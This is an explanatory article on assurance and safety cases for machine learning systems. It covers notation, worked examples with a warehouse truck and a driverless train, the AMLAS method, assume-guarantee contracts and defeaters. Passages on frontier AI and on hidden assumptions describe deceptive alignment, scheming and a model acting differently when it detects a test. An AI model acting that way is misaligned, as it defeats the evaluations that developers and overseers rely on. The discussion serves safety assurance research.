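# Assurance cases for machine learning systems and how failed assumptions affect their safety claims

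## What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers write one when people will have to rely on a system before anyone can learn from experience how it behaves, as with the shutdown system of a new reactor or a pump that feeds drugs into a patient's bloodstream. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. In other assurance cases, the main claim is that the system is secure or reliable. Developers of autonomous vehicles now write safety cases for systems that contain machine learning, and some companies that train large language models publish risk reports with similar arguments.

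*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025), which contains the current international vocabulary for the field, defines an assurance case as an auditable record that gives a convincing and sound argument for a claim, based on tangible evidence and in a given context. "Sound" has its meaning from logic. An argument is valid if the truth of all its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. One false premise makes an argument unsound, so under a literal reading of the definition, a document with a false premise is no longer an assurance case, although in practice people still call it one.

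In the same vocabulary, a claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property under stated conditions. The companion standard on the structure of cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), gives the example claim that a memory board fails less than once in a thousand years of operation. The top claim is the overall statement a case supports, and subclaims are the narrower statements beneath it. An argument step derives one claim from others, or from evidence such as test results, inspections and audits. Context defines the terms and the setting in which the claims hold.

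An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but the case does not support. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives an example from aviation. An engineer might argue that part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. This argument assumes that the aircraft has no other mode of operation. Rushby points out that assumptions and subclaims have much the same logical role, since the conclusion needs both to be true. In practice, they differ because the case gives readers evidence for its subclaims but not for its assumptions.

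### A small case and two ways to draw it

An invented example is a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. A camera feeds a learned detector, and the truck brakes when the detector reports a person in the truck's path. The table shows a small safety case for the truck, with each part's name in the two most common notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

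| Part of the case | In the truck example | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The truck fails to stop for a person in its path in at most 2 of every 1,000 approaches. | Goal | Claim |
| Context | One named warehouse, speeds up to 2 metres per second, and a failure rate that the site's owner has agreed to tolerate at that speed. | Context | Text within the claim |
| Argument step | The truck fails to stop only if the detector misses the person or the brakes overrun, so the overall failure rate cannot exceed the sum of the two. | Strategy | Argument |
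| Subclaim 1 | The detector fails to report a person five metres ahead in at most 1 of every 1,000 approaches. | Goal | Claim |
| Evidence for subclaim 1 | A test on 20,000 recorded approaches, with 8 misses. | Solution | Evidence |
| Assumption under subclaim 1 | The recorded approaches resemble those that the truck will meet in service. | Assumption | Side condition of the argument |
| Subclaim 2 | After a report at five metres, the brakes fail to stop the truck in time in at most 1 of every 1,000 stops. | Goal | Claim |
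| Evidence for subclaim 2 | A rig test of 10,000 stops under full load, with 2 overruns. | Solution | Evidence |

The top claim follows from the two subclaims by arithmetic, since 1 in 1,000 plus 1 in 1,000 is 2 in 1,000. This step is deductive, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. The steps from test results to subclaims are inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly supports the subclaims but doesn't guarantee them. Rushby recommends that assurance cases in general use deductive upper steps, so that all of the uncertainty is in the steps based directly on evidence. He concedes that current practice does not require deductive upper steps and that his proposal may not be feasible.

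Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, now maintains the definition in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms, solutions are circles, and assumptions are ovals marked with the letter A. Solid-headed arrows run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach context and assumptions. Two rules matter when tracing the effects of an error. First, an assumption attached to a goal or strategy covers the whole argument beneath it, so the writer need not repeat it lower down. Second, although the diagram may contain no loops, one element may support several others, so a single false statement can support more than one branch.

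CAE comes from Adelard, a London safety consultancy. According to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the argument node is optional. When the support for a claim is straightforward, the writer can link the claim directly to what supports it. Rushby finds CAE and GSN similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. The methods for using them differ more, since CAE users tend to write longer justifications for each step, while GSN users tend to put more of the argument in the diagram. Neither notation makes an argument true, and SCSC says that GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts.

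### Where safety cases come from

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases for reactor design in the late 1950s, after the 1957 Windscale accident, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Rushby traces the wider idea to a government committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. The committee argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to the operator. Several disasters then increased support for the idea. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy led the European Community to require safety reports from hazardous plants. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. Reportable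 offshore accidents fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade of their adoption, but other parts of offshore regulation changed in the same years, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to safety cases. By the late 1990s, when Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* surveyed the requirements, explicit safety cases were also used for railways and military systems.

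These early cases were mostly narratives about a design. They began to include an explicit argument in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied more on computers for safety functions, including shutdown. The engineers who worked on the safety case had no good way to fit computer systems into a narrative, so they added a requirement to explain how the evidence met the safety goals.

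Civil aviation relies on a list of objectives instead. DO-178C, its guideline for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and gives no explicit reasons for them. It includes assurance cases only as one way for a manufacturer to justify an alternative method. Lists of this kind have a strong record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements for it. But such lists are based on experience with earlier systems, and they specify what evidence a manufacturer must produce without explaining why that evidence is enough. When a system is of a new kind, nobody can tell from the list whether the same evidence is still sufficient. A regulator who also asks for the argument can check whether the reasoning holds for the new system.

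The drawback of this freedom is that the people who want approval choose both the evidence and the argument, and few outsiders may ever read the result. The safety case for a Royal Air Force Nimrod lost in 2006 had missed obvious risks. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the loss, later described a culture of "paper safety" in a speech to the nuclear industry (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the military's cases, because their writers had started from the belief that the aircraft was safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses still found in current practice. In June 2026 Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) replaced two of its guides for inspectors with a single simpler one. *Nuclear safety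 cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (ONR, 2026) describes the change as part of an effort to make safety cases practical, operational documents again.

### What machine learning changes

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. In the truck's detector the input is a camera image x, and the output f(x; w) is a score for the presence of a person, which depends on the weights w. To train it, developers collect images x₁ to xₙ with correct answers y₁ to yₙ, usually supplied by human annotators. They also choose a loss function ℓ, which gives a high value when the output is far from the correct answer. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss small:

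L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The usual procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands or millions of times. No engineer writes down what a person looks like. The finished detector is a long list of numbers whose behaviour follows from the data, the loss function and the search.

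A reviewer of ordinary software can trace a written requirement into the code, but this isn't possible for a learned component. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that the data specify what the component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 24,082 different forms, while a large training set might hold a few million images. Developers have to trust that the model will respond sensibly to inputs that lie between its examples, but sometimes it has learned something other than what they intended. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on the snow in the background of the bear pictures. It would have scored well on any test set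 in which the bears also stood in snow.

There is also a gap between what people want and what they manage to specify. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, a 2023 paper from a Fraunhofer Institute team, follows earlier work in calling this the semantic gap and attributes it partly to the complexity of the environment. Nobody has a complete definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, which is the main reason for using machine learning to detect pedestrians.

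Mathematical proof can close little of this gap at present. Existing methods can certify a network against some narrow classes of altered input, but they do not scale to large networks, and the National Academies conclude that verification has to rely on testing. A test runs the model on examples held back from training and counts the errors. The truck's detector missed 8 people in 20,000 approaches, an error rate of 0.04 per cent. This is good evidence about approaches like the recorded ones, but it applies to the truck's working life only if that working life resembles the recordings. The truck's case therefore has to assume this resemblance, and any claim about the future behaviour of a learned component that rests on test results needs an assumption of the same kind.

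The truck's detector is a narrow learned component inside an engineered system. It has one job, its engineers can describe the conditions it will work in (its operating domain), and the parts around it limit the harm its errors can cause. A speed limiter, for example, works the same way whatever the detector reports. A safety case is much harder to make for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large and varied collection, then train it further towards the behaviour they want. The same model may then draft a contract, write software or operate a computer through a chain of actions. No one can list all its tasks in advance, so a test set can cover only some of them. Its safety case may also have to address misalignment, the model's tendency to pursue aims or take actions that its developers did not intend, which a count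 of errors on labelled examples does not measure.

### When one statement is false

Suppose the warehouse adds a night shift, but every approach recorded in the detector test took place during the day. The assumption under subclaim 1 is now false. The test result is still correct, but it is no longer evidence of how often the detector will miss a person in service. Subclaim 2 is still supported because darkness doesn't affect the brakes.

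In strict logic, an assurance case with a false supporting statement is unsound and no longer establishes its top claim, though that claim may still be true. The detector may do just as well at night, or it may miss one person in five, and the case as written doesn't show which. A site manager who has to decide whether the truck runs tonight needs to know how much of the top claim is still supported.

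"How much" can mean two things. One is the confidence that a reasonable person should still have in the top claim as it stands, meaning the probability that the claim is true. This differs from the failure rate inside the claim. For example, the manager might be 60 per cent confident that the truck fails in at most 2 of every 1,000 approaches. The other is the strongest weaker claim that the remaining evidence still supports, such as the same failure rate for the day shift alone. Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted method for grading the strength of an inductive argument, so neither can be read off a diagram.

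The answer also depends on what else in the case relies on the false assumption. The brake engineers may have chosen their test loads from the same daytime records, and the night shift may carry heavier pallets. If so, a single change in the warehouse's hours has weakened both subclaims, and a diagram that attaches the assumption only to the detector will not show this.

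## How a case is built for a machine learning system

The warehouse truck's case started from a failure rate that the site's owner had already agreed to tolerate. Engineers usually have to derive such numbers, starting from the harm that the whole system could do. They identify the system's hazards, meaning the conditions that could lead to harm, and set safety requirements that keep the risk from each hazard tolerable. They then divide those requirements among the system's parts, which determines how well a learned component has to perform.

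### From hazards to requirements

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that looks for wildfires. A neural network on board examines each image and alerts a ground station when it detects a fire. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The system must therefore locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. The other hazard is a false alert, which occupies crews that a real fire may need. The system must therefore raise false alerts no more often than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. None of these requirements refers to a neural network. Detecting more fires also makes the limit on false alerts harder to meet, because a more sensitive detector usually raises more of them.

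The same steps apply to an invented driverless train that runs at up to 80 kilometres per hour on a rural line, where vehicles, animals and fallen trees sometimes block the track. A camera feeds a learned detector. A lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, feeds a second detector that follows a fixed rule and reports anything that stands more than 30 centimetres above the rails. The train brakes if either detector reports an obstacle, and from full speed it needs 250 metres to stop. Its engineers identify two hazards. The train may hit an obstacle, or it may brake hard for no reason and throw standing passengers to the floor.

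For the collision hazard, the railway and its regulator agree that the train may fail to stop in at most 2 in 10,000 encounters with an obstacle. The engineers allow the brake 1 failure in 10,000 and each detector 1 miss in 100, since two independent detectors with that miss rate would both miss only 1 obstacle in 10,000. The second detector makes the camera's requirement much easier to meet, but only if the two detectors fail independently.

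### Six stages for the learned component

For the camera detector, the engineers can follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of argument in Goal Structuring Notation, and together these form the component's safety case. The team works through the stages alongside development and may return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

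The team begins with scoping, in which it records the requirement that the system's engineers have set for the component and describes the component, the system and the environment. For the train, the requirement is to report any obstacle on the track while the train can still stop. The scoping argument contains an explicit assumption that this requirement is correct, which the safety case for the whole train has to support. If the hazard analysis overlooked obstacles lower than 30 centimetres, the detector can pass all six stages and the train can still derail.

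In the requirements stage, the team turns that instruction into measurable properties of a model. Hawkins and colleagues always want requirements on both performance and robustness, the ability to cope with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. In their example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the detector must place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and recognise people in any pose and across a defined range of lighting. The evidence consists of validation results from expert review or from simulating a vehicle whose detector meets the requirements. If the simulated vehicle still hits pedestrians, the requirements are wrong.

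The data stage produces separate data sets for development, the developers' own tests and verification. The team sets requirements for their relevance to the operating domain, completeness, accuracy and balance. It logs how it generated the data and records how far each set meets the requirements. Completeness is rarely possible, since even a classifier for 43 road signs has 16,856 combinations to cover with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. Accuracy depends heavily on the labels. Krause and colleagues, whom the guidance cites, cut a model's errors by 30 per cent when they had retinal specialists settle disagreements through adjudication instead of a majority vote.

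The model learning stage produces the results of the developers' own tests and a development log that gives the reason for each important choice. Habli and colleagues describe how a hazard can shape this stage. A system that recommended drug doses for sepsis had learned to recommend sudden large changes in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. Such changes can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. The researchers added a penalty for large changes to the loss function and gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, the system recommended sudden large changes in 8 per cent of cases.

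For verification, people who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the model against every requirement, using data the developers have never seen. They choose realistic cases that are likely to make the model fail. Their evidence is the test results and a log showing how they kept the data from the developers. They may also use mathematical proof, but a proof that a network gives the same answer for one image whenever the pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little evidence of how the network will perform in rain.

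In the deployment stage, the team installs the model in the system and tests the two together in realistic scenarios. It records the errors it expects from the model and shows how the system will tolerate them. It also has to monitor the main assumptions during operation. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that hands control back to its driver when the light falls below a set level. A driverless train would need a different response, such as slowing down until it can stop within the visible distance.

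*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through these stages for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, and *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses in healthcare, car manufacturing and aerospace. These applications show that teams can carry out the method, but not that it prevents accidents. AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and reward.

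### The train's case

The table shows the train's case for the collision hazard. The claims about data, training, verification and deployment together support the claim about the camera detector.

| Part of the case | Statement | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The train fails to stop short of an obstacle in at most 2 of every 10,000 encounters. | The argument step below |
| Context | One named line, speeds up to 80 kilometres per hour, and obstacles more than 30 centimetres high. | Hazard analysis for the whole train |
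| Argument step | The train fails to stop only if both detectors miss the obstacle or the brake fails. | Design of the train |
| Camera claim | The camera detector fails to report an obstacle at 250 metres in at most 1 of every 100 encounters. | The next four claims |
| Data claim | The three data sets are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for this purpose. | Data log and validation results |
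| Training claim | The developers chose a suitable model and trained it properly. | Development log and internal test results |
| Verification claim | The detector meets its limit on images that its developers have not seen. | 5,000 recorded encounters, with 30 misses |
| Deployment claim | The detector works as well on the train as it did in verification. | Integration tests and monitoring in service |
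| Assumption under the camera claim | The test images represent the line on which the train runs. | None inside the case |
| Lidar claim | The lidar detector fails to report an obstacle at 250 metres in at most 1 of every 100 encounters. | 5,000 trials on a test track, with 25 misses |
| Brake claim | The brake fails to stop the train within 250 metres in at most 1 of every 10,000 stops. | 40,000 stops on a test rig, with no failures |
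| Assumption under the argument step | The two detectors miss obstacles independently of each other. | None inside the case |

The case still has to assume that the images represent the line, even though the data stage includes a check of their relevance. The team can only compare the images with its own list of conditions, such as rain, low sun and tunnels, so it cannot check for conditions that nobody thought of. Real obstacles are also rare, so the team would have to stage most of the 5,000 encounters by placing dummies and felled branches on a closed track. The data claim can make the assumption more plausible, but the evidence will never fully establish it.

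### From a system target to a requirement on the model

The camera claim has to be precise enough to test and strong enough to support the claim above it. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that proposed safety cases for perception components lacked the argument that connects a component's performance to the safety requirements on the vehicle. Engineers can make this connection with an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component will do provided that certain conditions hold. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the contract for a learned system M as:

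∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

For every possible input i, if the assumptions A hold, then the output M(i) satisfies the guarantee G. For the train's camera, A might say that the lens is clean and the track is visible for at least 250 metres, and G that the detector reports any obstacle in that stretch. Nobody can prove this for every image, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC

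Here AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantee holds when the assumptions hold. It is 0.99 for the train's camera, counting each encounter with an obstacle as one input. The probability depends on how often each input occurs in service, and Burton points out that nobody knows this distribution exactly for a complex environment. A measured failure rate is therefore an approximation even when every assumption holds.

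If A is false for some input, the implication is true whatever the model does. In thick fog, the detector could miss every obstacle without breaking its contract. A safety case therefore needs a separate argument that the assumptions hold in service, a point Burton notes but does not develop. Published work often leaves out the assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of machines under computer control, reports that assumptions about perception appear less often with safety guarantees than with guarantees of feasibility or performance. Writing a separate contract for each operating situation, such as rain with high wind, can make the assumptions more specific, as in *CUBICS* (2026).

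The detector's guarantees are the assumptions the rest of the train makes about it, so engineers can derive the detector's contract from the needs of the whole system. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) automatically compute the weakest condition on a network's outputs that keeps the system safe, whichever network is used. *Pacti* (2023) describes a tool that takes the contracts for a vehicle and its controller and works out what the object detector must still guarantee. The perception contracts in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) specify a set of permissible outputs for each state of the system. The set must contain the real perception module's outputs for at least part of the environment, and every output in it must be safe to pass to the controller.

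A full numerical derivation comes from Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "no entry" signs so that the system can warn the pilot. The safety assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images in the time available and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least 6 of them, so it fails when it misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent, then:

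P(failure) = Σₖ₌₇¹² C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. The result equals the target of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 0.5 in 10,000. A model that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore meet a target 500 times stricter.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent from one image to the next. Consecutive images show the same sign in the same light, so a model that misses it once is likely to miss it again. If the model either detected a sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, the system would miss one sign in ten. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements, and that engineers must verify them on real, correlated sequences. This defence is reasonable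 if engineers test the requirement on whole sequences as well as the one on single images, because a per-image miss rate of 0.1 does not by itself establish that the system meets its target.

The same problem makes average accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, a poor safety measure. If 1 image in 10,000 contains an obstacle, a detector that never reports anything is 99.99 per cent accurate. Counting only the images with obstacles fixes this but still doesn't show how the misses are distributed. One detector might miss a tenth of the images at random, while another misses every image of a grey cow at dusk. The two can have the same average, but only the second is sure to cause a collision with the cow, because it never detects it. Burton therefore suggests limits on the number of successive errors and on how unevenly errors fall across types of input.

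Averages also give every error the same weight. Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than reading it as 30. The best model can also depend on the conditions. Habli and colleagues report a comparison of six image classifiers in which the best model changed as the images became hazier, so a ranking on clear images would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for a misty line.

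### General-purpose systems

All of this depends on knowing what the component is for, which the developer of a large language model may not know. Two recent proposals try to extend safety cases to this situation. One is the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument by Habli and colleagues, several of whom also developed AMLAS. At the top is an ethical argument, in which developers have to justify how they distribute benefits, risks and limits on human autonomy among the people affected. Below it are arguments about the whole system in its setting, and below those are arguments about the models inside it. A model trained for one purpose gets an AMLAS argument, while a general-purpose model gets a different one. When developers adapt a general-purpose model to a specific task, the case links the two arguments. If the railway built its camera detector from a general-purpose vision model,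 its case would need both arguments.

In the argument for a general-purpose model, the developer takes each dangerous capability in turn and has to show either that the model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable outcomes or that controls reduce the risk. This structure adapts a 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues for advanced AI systems. Habli and colleagues regard safety as a property of a system in a context, but they accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any context. They want developers to show with high confidence that models lack these capabilities, and then to assess the remaining risk once they know how people will use the model. Their proposal is a template for where the arguments belong, and they say the field urgently needs case studies on real systems.

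In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from how AI systems differ from reactors and trains. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and there may be no correct answers to test it against. A company may also run an application that depends on another company's model. Because that model can change without notice, the company cannot freeze the system its safety case describes. Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases and offer reusable patterns for these difficulties. For example, when nobody can define a correct output, a developer may argue that the system adds no risk compared with the people or software it replaces. The paper applies this approach to a government system that evaluates tenders.

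Comparing a new system with the existing human or automated one makes some claims testable that otherwise would not be. But a claim of "no worse than before" supports a safety claim only on the assumption that the earlier system was safe enough and the new one does the same job at a similar scale. Lee and colleagues note that the existing systems were often never formally certified.

### Where should a frontier AI case begin?

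Safety engineers and AI safety researchers disagree about how much of the established method should carry over to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise what they call alignment safety cases, those proposed by frontier AI companies and the researchers around them. Habli also helped to develop AMLAS and the BIG argument. They argue that researchers justify safety cases for frontier AI by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries, and that this justification works only if useful techniques from those industries carry over too.

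Feakins and colleagues think that alignment safety cases lack much of the technique. They mainly object that these cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. They say an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. They want a case to begin with hazards, cover the choice of data and training methods, and stay in use until the developer retires the model. They also object to narrow definitions of harm. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when its consequences reach that size.

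One of their weaker criticisms is that a case about cyberattacks supports a claim directly with evidence, without an argument in between. But Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the notation the case uses, allows this when the support is straightforward. A better objection is that the claim "this system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" is too broad for its support to be straightforward.

One worked example covers two hazards under the top claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One hazard is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model gets this ability partly from its training text, and the developer cannot remove all the relevant material. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains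 the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

The other hazard is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The argument again combines controls during development, deployment and later use. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk.

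These examples show the order of the work, but not how to decide when the risk is low enough. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a tiny chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity of the harm seem infinite. They turn to the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets an operator stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. That principle needs a finite estimate of the harm, because no cost would be disproportionate if the harm were unbounded.

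There are also good reasons to start with the finished model. Lee and colleagues argue that developers cannot list every hazard before training if they discover the model's capabilities afterwards. If the tests are good enough, evidence that a model cannot help with a cyberattack also applies to every use of that model, however the developer trained it. Deployment is a natural point for a decision, and Clymer and colleagues say their framework could also apply to decisions about whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues concede that later work discusses development, though briefly, and that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work on frontier models.

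Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases because the approach looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. This weakens any argument for safety cases based on the record of other industries, including the argument that Feakins and colleagues want to repair. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the format itself, arguing that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues answer that building a proper safety case involves collecting such evidence throughout development.

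For weapons knowledge, a developer can combine the two starting points by filtering dangerous material out of the training data and then testing whether the finished model still has the knowledge. Deceptive alignment is harder to address from either starting point. A model that hides its aims may pass the tests that a deployment argument relies on, which is a strong reason to want evidence from development as well. But that evidence requires knowing which training choices make deception more or less likely, and a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute lists this as an open question.

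## What an assumption is and how it can fail

The train's safety case assumes that the test images represent the line and that the two detectors miss obstacles independently of each other. The argument needs both assumptions, and nothing in the case supports either.

Whether a statement is an assumption therefore depends on the case around it. If the railway filmed the line for a year, compared the film with the test images and put the results in the case, "The test images represent the line" would become a subclaim. Conversely, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) note in a set of templates for machine learning systems that a claim becomes an assumption when its writer asserts it as true without justification. Assurance 2.0, the method described in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024), is stricter. It requires the writer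 to mark each assumption and give a reason for accepting it. The reason need not be an argument with its own evidence, but a claim with no reason counts as unsupported. This distinguishes a deliberate decision to rely on something from an unfinished part of the case.

A context statement, such as the one that names the train's line, only limits what the claims cover. If the railway moves the train to another line, the top claim does not become false, because it doesn't cover the new line. But anyone who uses the case to approve the train's daily running also assumes that the railway will keep it on the named line.

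Evidence is a record of something that people observed. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish between what a piece of evidence is and what it means. For example, engineers may have measured that the detector missed 30 of 5,000 recorded obstacles, and want to infer that it misses at most 1 obstacle in 100 on this line. The assumption that the images represent the line justifies this inference. In Assurance 2.0, a statement with this role is called a side claim.

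### Three hard examples

"The labels are correct" is an assumption unless the case reports an independent check of the labels, which would make it a subclaim. The assumption is easy to miss because the number that the case presents as evidence already depends on it. The railway's team knows the right label for every dummy and branch it placed on the track itself, but for real obstacles it relies on annotators who watch the recordings. If an annotator overlooks a branch that the detector also misses, that encounter is never counted. The detector's limit is 1 miss in 100, and 21 overlooked branches of this kind would push its true result over the limit.

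A log of who had access to the test data can support the statement that the detector was never trained on them, but that statement can be true without being enough for the safety argument. Suppose the training and test sets contain different frames from the same journey. No test image was used in training, but the detector was trained on a picture of the same branch taken a tenth of a second earlier. The argument needs the stronger statement that the test images are as new to the detector as the images it will process in service. A company that builds on another developer's model often cannot inspect the training data, so it may have to assume even the weaker statement.

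"The model behaves the same when tested as when used" combines two claims, that the test inputs resemble those in service and that the model treats both in the same way. For the train, engineers can support the second claim by showing that the installed software and hardware match what they tested. This is harder for a large language model, because a test may contain signs that it is a test, and a misaligned model might respond to them. More tests of the same kind cannot show whether the second claim is true, since every new result also comes from a test. The developer would need other evidence, such as records from real use or an examination of the model's internal workings.

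### Hidden and expired assumptions

An assumption is hidden if the argument needs it but nobody has written it down. According to the train's case, the train fails to stop only if both detectors miss the obstacle or the brake fails. That is true for a fallen tree but not for a deer that steps onto the track 100 metres ahead, because the train needs 250 metres to stop from full speed. This step of the argument holds only if every obstacle is already on the track when the train is 250 metres away, and that assumption is not written in the case.

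A hidden assumption is often a side claim that the case leaves out. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues say that writers often omit side claims from an outline to keep it short, but that a real case has to include and justify them. Other assumptions stay hidden because engineers draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how this leaves out the people and institutions around a machine. It cites Jatho and colleagues, who applied a wider form of hazard analysis to a system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

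Assumptions also differ in when they fail. Some are false from the start. If there have always been deer on the railway line, the case never supported its top claim, and the years in which the train ran under that case should not reassure anyone. Other assumptions are true when the engineers write the case and become false later, as the warehouse truck's did when the night shift began. The case still holds for the period before the change, so the date of the change matters. Careful review can uncover an assumption that was false from the start, but not one that has yet to become false, so somebody has to watch for the change. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a record for each reason to doubt a case, with a field for the assumptions behind the reviewers' judgement of that doubt. When the context changes, reviewers can see which judgements to reconsider.

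### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a case. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) divides defeaters into three kinds by their target and illustrates them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

| Kind of defeater | Target | For Tweety | For the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin. | Deer step onto the track too close for the train to stop. |
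| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is really a bat. | The team tested an older version of the detector than the one on the train. |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is a bird of a flying species but is too young to fly. | The count of 30 misses is right, but the team filmed every encounter in summer, and the line has snow in winter. |

An undercutting defeater is the easiest to overlook, because the images may be real and the labels and count correct, yet the conclusion still doesn't follow. A failed assumption about how well a test represents service usually undercuts the argument in this way, while a failed assumption about labels undermines the evidence. The boundary depends partly on wording. If the case had described its evidence as "30 misses in 5,000 representative encounters", the snow would make that description false and undermine the evidence. Engineers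 don't need to agree on how to classify a doubt, but looking for all three kinds makes them examine the evidence and the reasoning as well as the claim.

### Confidence from answered doubts

Goodenough and colleagues use defeaters to define confidence. They start from eliminative induction, which Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 as a way to establish a theory by ruling out the reasons it might be false. Eliminative argumentation applies this idea to safety. Engineers list the reasons to doubt a claim, then use evidence or argument to eliminate them, so a successful test adds confidence only when someone can name the doubt it removes.

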